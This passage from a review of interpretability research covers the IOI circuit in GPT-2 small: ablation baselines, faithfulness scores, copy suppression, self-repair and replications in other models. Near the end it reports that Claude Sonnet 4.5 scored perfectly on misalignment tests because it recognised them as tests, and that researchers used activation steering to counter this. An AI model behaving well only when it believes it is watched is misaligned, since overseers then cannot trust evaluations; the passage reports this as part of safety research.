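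The effect of the number of ABC prompts is odd, because averaging over more prompts should give a better estimate of the same thing. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% with about four prompts. They suspected that an average over so few still leans toward particular wrong names, while a larger sample only erases information. They also found an apparent oversight in the public IOI code, which divides the requested prompts among all the templates, so each average uses far fewer than the user asked for. The IOI team used a different codebase for the paper, but these lines probably came from that codebase.

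The order of the arithmetic also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. In another invented example, the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Taking percentages first also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. A reviewer had raised the point with the IOI team, who replied that the order makes no difference because averaging is linear, but that holds only for differences, not for ratios.

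Scores varied so much between prompts that the average describes few of them. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Miller and colleagues concluded that a circuit is only correct relative to an ablation. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information, so the circuit can omit the connection, but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit must include the connection. The ACDC paper searched by resampling but used the zero-ablation circuit as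 the correct answer, and none of its three methods recovered that circuit perfectly. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the answer and had all three methods score connections, every method recovered it perfectly. Some of the errors that automatic methods make against hand-found circuits may therefore come from using different ablations.

### Corrupted prompts and measures of success

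Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had already found a similar problem when they looked for important heads one at a time. They ran GPT-2 small on a corrupted IOI prompt, restored one head's output from the normal prompt, and measured how far this recovered the correct answer. They corrupted prompts by either changing the second "John" to "Mary" or adding random noise to its embedding. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads.

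| Corruption | Measure | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate-token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No combination found the whole circuit, and the results also depended on which word was corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first two names instead of the third, almost every technique found all three name movers.

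Noise seems to disrupt how the model works as well as remove information. On normal prompts the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object, but with noise they give the two names similar amounts (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after a name swap but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10, which helps with the task, look harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping names whenever possible.

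They object to probability as a measure because it cannot fall below zero. After a name swap, the model gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. Detection required a fall of at least 0.027, and head 11.10, a negative name mover, caused a fall of only 0.022. With ABC prompts the starting probability is just 0.0005, and probability detects neither negative name mover. The logit difference still detects both because it can fall below zero.

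### Conventions in 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a common recommendation is to take replacement values from a matching corrupted prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide, recommends this over zero and mean ablation, and describes the mean as only slightly more principled than zero. *MIB* (2025) scored every circuit this way, and its results show that a circuit can match the full model less closely if the search for it used a different ablation. Its scores measure distance from the full model's behavior, where 0 is a perfect match and random circuits score 0.75. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits found with edge attribution patching scored 0.03 when the search used corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it used averages. On Llama-3.1 the difference was smaller, with scores of 0.01 and 0.04. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that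 score other models' answers, also uses corrupted inputs by default. It offers zero ablation for cases where no matching pair exists, with a warning that this pushes the model outside its normal range.

Studies vary more in their choice of baseline than the advice does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation throughout. It also defines "completeness" differently from the IOI team, as a test of whether ablating the circuit hurts the model as much as ablating everything. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to languages with little training data, also relies on mean ablation and keeps zero ablation as a check, because zero-ablation scores were more variable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments, though it acknowledges that zero is arbitrary, and repeats them with averages over corrupted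 prompts.

Repeating an experiment with a different ablation is probably the most useful of these habits, because the answer sometimes changes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the kind of input the researchers had extracted them from. This advantage appeared in every model under resampling, but it disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation, so it probably reflected the replacement values more than real specialization. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses corrupted prompts for every circuit and compares circuit sizes only under that rule. When its circuits for completing Python documentation were tested with mean ablation instead, two scored 0.00 and a third 0.92. In other cases the choice makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to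 add one to every sum. Removing the heads responsible made it return to ordinary addition whether the researchers used zeros, averages or values from another prompt.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, give another reason to report the spread of results. They found that a component's effect varied widely between inputs even when they measured it exactly, so they argue that circuit discovery should be treated as statistical estimation.

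### Which parts of the baseline lasted

Later researchers reused the IOI team's materials more than its score. The ABC prompts became a standard way to corrupt IOI sentences. The ACDC team used them, Zhang and Nanda tested them, Li and Janson based their yardstick on the same idea, and Miller's team drew all its replacement values from them. Later work also reused the 01 prompts from the greater-than project, which Li and Janson adopted unchanged. Researchers kept using the logit difference too, and *MIB* chose it on Zhang and Nanda's advice. Public code made all this easier to copy, including the apparent oversight in how the code counts prompts.

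The 87% was harder to reuse, because few later studies tested circuits the same way. Two faithfulness percentages for one circuit are comparable if they use the same model, prompts and reference distribution, the same six choices, and the same measure, order of averaging and zero point. The IOI team's percentage is zero when the model has no preference between the names. *MIB*'s score is zero when the circuit's preference equals the one left after every component is replaced, which depends on the corrupted prompts. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 and the circuit's is 2.0. The IOI team's formula gives 57%. If the corrupted prompts reverse the answer, so that the fully ablated model scores −3.5, *MIB*'s formula gives 5.5 out of 7, or 79%. With ABC prompts the fully ablated model should have almost no preference, so the two formulas nearly agree.

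## Replicating and extending the results, in GPT-2 small and beyond

Researchers can check whether the heads in the IOI circuit do what Wang and colleagues described, even if they disagree about how much of GPT-2 small's behavior the circuit accounts for. They can re-run the experiments on the same weights, which mainly tests the code and the choices behind it. They can also test the same model on new prompts, to see whether the explanation covers more than the sentences it came from, or look for the circuit in another model. Only this last check can show whether the finding applies to language models in general or just to GPT-2 small.

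### Re-running the experiments

Redwood made the IOI paper's experiments easy to re-run. The README of its code release, *Easy Transformer*, links to a Colab notebook that runs them in a browser. Redwood called the release a "one-time code drop" and directed anyone who wanted to build on it to TransformerLens. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda discussed the paper on video with three of its authors and linked to their code, their overview notebook and a notebook of his own. He posted it before the REMIX application deadline of 13 November 2022, so outsiders had several ways to repeat the main results within about two weeks of the paper's release.

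Rerunning the same code on the same weights and prompts should give the same numbers apart from rounding, so a matching result is hardly any evidence that the explanation is right. Writing new code is a better test because it can expose choices that the original researchers did not notice they had made. By writing new code, Miller and colleagues found that the 87% faithfulness score depended on averaging over very few prompts.

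Reproducing a known result with new code does not rule out a mistake. On a personal blog, Patel set out to recover five published induction heads of GPT-2 small with about 300 lines of numpy, a general library for arithmetic on arrays. The first release reported all five. Two hours later, Patel realized that the scoring formula was off by one position. It measured attention to the earlier copy of the current token, where duplicate-token heads attend, instead of the token after that copy, where induction heads attend. The tests had passed because Patel had written them to the same wrong formula, and Patel noticed the error only when trying to explain the formula in prose.

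With the correct formula, the five heads ranked highest, scoring between 0.81 and 0.93, and the next head scored 0.55. When Patel zeroed those five heads, the loss on repeated text rose from 0.71 to 5.31. Zeroing five other heads from the middle and later layers raised it only to 0.91. The corrected result is solid, but its match with the published list is not evidence of that, because the faulty version had reported the same match.

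Agreement with a published result is even weaker evidence when the checker may already know that result. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six published circuits, including those for IOI, greater-than and acronyms in GPT-2 small, and had it run experiments to determine what each component does. A second language model compared its descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better than the same model did when given a fixed batch of experimental results. It also showed signs of having memorized at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial cues. This problem is especially likely with circuits in GPT-2 small, because so many papers and tutorials describe them.

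### New prompts for the same circuit

The three-step rule's predictions can fail on new prompts. Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small usually prefers the correct name even when both names occur twice, a case where the rule gives no answer.

Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, systematically studied prompts that mention the indirect object two or three times. They found that the IOI circuit handled these prompts surprisingly well. The model reused all of the circuit's components and added only some connections from the input.

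The isolated circuit's success is less impressive than it sounds, because of an effect the team called S2 Hacking, after the subject's second mention. Wang and colleagues included the duplicate-token and induction heads in the circuit only at that position, and the standard test replaces the heads' outputs with averages everywhere else. A second "Mary" therefore affects the isolated circuit much less than the full model, which is partly why the circuit can get the answer right on prompts that defeat its own algorithm.

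A forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, describes a gentler version of the test on the full model. Its author repeated the indirect object's name in a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", and compared the results with those for the same sentence with "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, the logit difference was on average only 0.23 lower with the repeated name, and the model preferred the right name on 94.5% of prompts instead of 95.4%.

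The duplicate-token heads detected the repetition. From the extra "Mary", they put 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the first "Mary", about as much as they put on the subject's first mention in an ordinary prompt. In the Cedar Park sentences this attention was close to zero. But the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", although two of them shifted somewhat towards the extra "Mary".

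Repetition alone does not make the model avoid a name, because the S-inhibition heads also select which repeated name to act on. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain why those heads attend to the subject's second mention, and the post includes no patching that could settle it. The selection is also less reliable in some sentences than in others. In the original experiments, "Mary had a good day" caused many errors, while "Mary Park" had almost no effect.

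Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt instead of assuming that one circuit covers them all. Their method starts from the parts of the model that write the answer. For each attention head among them, it splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier parts and removes the most influential ones until the head no longer attends to the word in question. It then repeats the procedure on the parts that made those contributions. The method needs no corrupted prompts.

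The circuits for GPT-2 small fell into clusters by the order in which a sentence names the two people. Heads in different clusters received different signals, and so identified the recipient in different ways. This fits earlier observations that the IOI circuit's faithfulness score depends on the order of the names and that the model's logit difference varies a great deal between prompts. The circuit's 26 heads look like a composite of several related mechanisms.

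### What the negative heads do in ordinary text

Wang and colleagues had guessed that heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the correct name, help the model hedge. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) extended the study of head 10.7 from the IOI sentences to ordinary web text.

When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 generally attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", a model that copies too much would predict "love" again. Lowering the score of "love" lets "war" rank higher. In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head lowers that score too. This works against the correct answer in IOI, but the same behavior improves the model's predictions overall.

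The model's weights support this description. When the head attends to a token, that same token is among the ten it suppresses most for 84.7% of GPT-2 small's vocabulary. To measure how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains, the team deleted everything else the head does. From each earlier word they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that word's own score, and only for the 5% of words that the model was already predicting most strongly. They then calculated

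effect explained = 1 − (D_kept / D_removed),

where D_kept is how far the model's predictions move after this partial deletion, and D_removed is how far they move when the head's whole direct effect gives way to an average. The result was 76.9%, over a broad sample of web text and not just one template. That is a much wider claim than any in the IOI paper, though it concerns a single head.

The hedging guess may still be right. By McDougall and colleagues' measure, head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, as one would expect if it hedges, while most other heads make the model more overconfident. They thought this might be a side effect of curbing naive copying, and left open why training produces such heads.

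### Backup heads and the dropout guess

Copy suppression also partly explains the backup name movers. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference barely fell, a kind of compensation that later researchers call self-repair. With the name movers gone, the residual stream predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the knockout, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total gain.

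Most of the rest came from the backup heads, which attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, so removing the name movers activates them. The team could not fully identify the signal the backup heads respond to. Erasing the residual stream direction that represents the name itself made little difference to most of them.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that the backups come from dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, researchers at Google DeepMind looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained without any dropout. When they removed whole attention layers while the model recalled facts, later layers again compensated. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers concluded that this disproved the dropout explanation.

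That is right as a general claim, since self-repair can clearly arise without dropout, but dropout may still have made GPT-2 small's backups stronger. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. But Pythia also has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dropout.

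Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed heads one at a time in several families of models and measured the effect on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in later layers across the model families, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes a model did better without the head.

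Some of the repair has nothing to do with other heads. Layer norm divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects the stream's size. Removing a useful head usually shrinks the stream, so the divisor drops to a smaller S′ and every remaining contribution counts for more. If the correct token's logit is L and the head's direct contribution changes by Δ, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · L + (S/S′) · Δ.

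Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect averages about 30% of a head's direct contribution. It may not reflect how the model is organized, because it follows from the arithmetic of removing a component.

Rushing and Nanda also questioned whether backup name movers are a separate class. On more general text, the backups sometimes move names without any ablation. The backups also moved names when given the residual stream that the name movers read. The researchers suggested that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one leaves a signal that the job is done. They called this speculative and pointed to evidence against it, such as the apparent lack of repair for induction heads.

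Self-repair is usually partial, which helps circuit research because an important head will still tend to look important under ablation, even after other heads compensate. The name movers in IOI are close to the worst case, so researchers who learned about ablation from this example might overestimate how often ablation fails so badly. Without the example, though, they probably would not have thought to look for self-repair.

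### GPT-2 medium and a second task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They found all the same main steps, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one.

One part differed from GPT-2 small, where the negative heads attend to the right name and lower its score. The only active negative head, 19.1, instead attends to the subject's second mention and lowers the score of the subject's name, which favours the right answer. It was the most important head for the logit difference. Assuming that it had the same role as the "negative name movers" in GPT-2 small would give the wrong sign for its effect.

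The team then studied a task that looks quite different. The prompt lists three objects and their colors, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one. GPT-2 small did too poorly to be worth studying. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colors but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The team compared the most important 2% of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in either set, 25 (78%) were in both. The color task used three heads that gather information about the question, in place of the three inhibition heads and head 19.1.

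The four missing heads were present in the model but did nothing useful. The inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colors and so favored none. When Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This result should be read with caution, because the researchers had to know which colors were wrong and so gave the model the answer. Forcing head 19.1 alone to attend to the wrong colors raised accuracy to 78.1%, because that head lowers the scores of whatever it attends to.

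After the intervention, the mover heads further along in the model attended less to the wrong colors, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Inhibition heads affect mover heads in the same way on IOI. So the connection between them works on a task with no names in it, and Wang and colleagues had found part of a more general mechanism for choosing which of several words to copy. Still, GPT-2 medium has the same design and training text as GPT-2 small, which makes it the easiest other model in which to find the circuit.

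### IOI in other families of models

Researchers have reused the task more widely than the circuit. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies tiny models that learn a simplified version of the task, with symbols instead of sentences. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), describes how the task was used to check whether existing tools still work on Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

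In models closer to GPT-2 small, researchers find related heads but different details. Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits in three models and had a language model describe what each signal between components represents. They counted a signal as interpretable if its description fitted significantly better with the texts that activate it than with random texts.

| Model | Components per circuit | Connections per circuit | Interpretable signals |
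|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 87 | 215 | 31% |

GPT-2 small's circuits depended on the order of the names, while those of Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, depended on smaller changes of wording. A researcher who had studied only GPT-2 small would have sorted Pythia's prompts by the wrong property. The last column also suggests that the method may describe less of what happens in larger models, since the share of signals it could describe halved between GPT-2 small and Gemma.

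Labels for attention heads can be unreliable in other models too. Earlier researchers had classed head 2.6 in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit as a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 pieces of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

In Gemma-3-4B, a later Google model, the clear division of labor among attention heads mostly disappears. *Test, then Route* (2026) looked for the heads that carry the choice between the two names to the last token. The strongest head restored only 27% of the difference between a prompt and its role-swapped version, and three of the top ten showed no tendency to copy the names they attended to. The paper used IOI as a comparison for another task and treated its ranking of the heads as a weak signal.

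Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different model family. He removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most damaging to remove, until a model had lost 80% of its logit difference on IOI. This took several removals in the Pythia models but only one in the Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh attributed the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. If he is right, many large modern models may be easier to study than GPT-2 small, since most of them use a similar design.

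The table shows his results, with a last column that follows from the number of heads that share each set of values.

| Model | Logit difference | Removals for 80% damage | Attention heads affected by each removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 5 | 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 2 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 1 | 7 |

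Zeroing one set of values in a Qwen model disables six or seven attention heads at once. Counted by heads, the Qwen circuits are no more concentrated than the Pythia ones. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical removal is also in the first layer, where damage tends to disrupt everything that follows. Patel saw this in GPT-2 small, where zeroing heads in the first three layers, which was meant to be a harmless control, raised the loss on repeated text by 553%. Venkatesh's controls were heads in the middle layers, so they do not rule out general damage from the first-layer removals. He acknowledged that differences in training data and tokenizers also complicate the comparison between Pythia and Qwen.

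None of these studies found Wang and colleagues' circuit intact outside the GPT-2 family, but their methods differed. Venkatesh counted removals, and *Test, then Route* ranked individual heads. Either method might have missed the 26-head circuit even in GPT-2 small, where the backup heads hide the loss of the name movers.

### Autoencoders and a version without layer norm

Some extensions of the original work are resources that other researchers can use, such as Joseph Bloom's set of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder works only on the model and layer it was trained on, and training a good set takes effort, so people who want ready-made features tend to use a model that already has them.

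*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* re-examines IOI at the level of sparse features. It compares prompts that GPT-2 small gets right with prompts it gets wrong, whereas Wang and colleagues' IOI paper set out to explain why the model usually succeeds. IOI suited this comparison because the model fails on about a fifth of the prompts by the paper's measure, the right answer is a single token, and the names, places and templates can be varied separately. The features could also be compared with the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified.

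In 2024, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, released a version of GPT-2 small without layer norm. Layer norm complicates interpretability because its divisor depends on the whole residual stream, so no component's effect on the output is fully separate from the others'. A researcher at Apollo replaced the divisor with a fixed average in one type of layer norm at a time, training the model further after each step until its loss recovered. Removing all the layer norms at once tended to damage the model permanently.

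| Test | Original GPT-2 small | Further training, layer norm kept | Further training, layer norm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on OpenWebText (web pages) | 3.095 | 2.989 | 3.014 |
| Loss on The Pile (mixed text) | 2.856 | 2.880 | 2.926 |
| Accuracy on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 29.56% | 29.82% | 29.54% |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, which show that removing layer norm worsens performance only slightly. The altered model loads into TransformerLens with a few extra lines of code, which a commenter posted under the announcement.

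The altered model's maker expected it to be similar to the original in many ways, but not to have identical mechanisms. The maker did not mind this, because the aim was a model nearly as good as GPT-2 and easier to interpret. The difference does matter for anyone building on the IOI circuit. The altered model would be a natural place to test how much self-repair comes from layer norm, but a researcher would first have to find the circuit again, and any change in the backup heads could just as well come from the extra training.

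### GPT-2 small as a model organism

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-2 small to the model organisms of biology, such as fruit flies and mice. Biologists concentrate on a few species because knowledge about them accumulates and much of it carries over to other animals. Copy suppression fits the comparison well. The IOI team noticed two heads that seemed to work against the task, McDougall and colleagues worked out what one of them does in general, and the same kind of head turned up in other models. Self-repair has a similar history. Researchers first encountered it as an annoyance in one experiment and later found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from another laboratory.

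The comparison with fruit flies is weaker in one respect, because everyone who studies GPT-2 small studies the same trained model. A laboratory has thousands of flies, so it can tell whether a trait belongs to the species or only to one fly. The closest equivalent for GPT-2 small is the set of five Stanford replicas, which is why the first problem in the list of IOI extensions was to look for the circuit in them.

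GPT-2 small is also unusual in using a single table both to read tokens and to predict them, which may encourage a model to predict that the current word will come again. McDougall and colleagues noted that the strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 small and the Stanford models, all of which share this design. They suggested the design as one possible reason that such heads form. It cannot be the only reason, because weaker negative heads exist in models with separate tables.

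So far, the general ideas have carried over much better than the details. Inhibition, copying and self-repair all appear elsewhere, but the sign of a head's effect changed between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and the property that separates one IOI circuit from another changed between GPT-2 small and Pythia. These results support using GPT-2 small to come up with hypotheses, but give little support to claims about how many heads a larger model will use or how clearly they will divide the work.

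### Which models researchers use in 2026

Circuit researchers in 2026 commonly work with several open models at once. Between them, the studies above use Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama models ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. GPT-2 small is often still included as the smallest model.

GPT-2 small is still the main subject when a study needs a circuit that someone has already worked out. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026) examines whether circuits reproduce a model's errors as well as its successes. It starts from Wang and colleagues' head groups and keeps their practice of averaging within each template, then adds and removes heads at particular token positions to search for a smaller circuit that still agrees with the model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), on methods for finding circuits, also uses the IOI templates on GPT-2 small. Both are tests of methods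 more than attempts to learn something new about the model.

Nanda, who brought many newcomers to GPT-2 small, has changed direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on his team's work at Google DeepMind, he argued for starting with problems that matter for the safety of current models and checking progress on tasks with measurable results. His leading example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored perfectly on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers at Anthropic took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. Without reverse engineering a circuit, they subtracted that difference, which made the model act more as if the situation were real.

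Nanda pointed out that this work became possible only recently, once models were capable enough to show such behavior. His team now studies training records from Gemini 3, and allows about two weeks of open-ended exploration before looking for a task to test whether the findings are true and useful.
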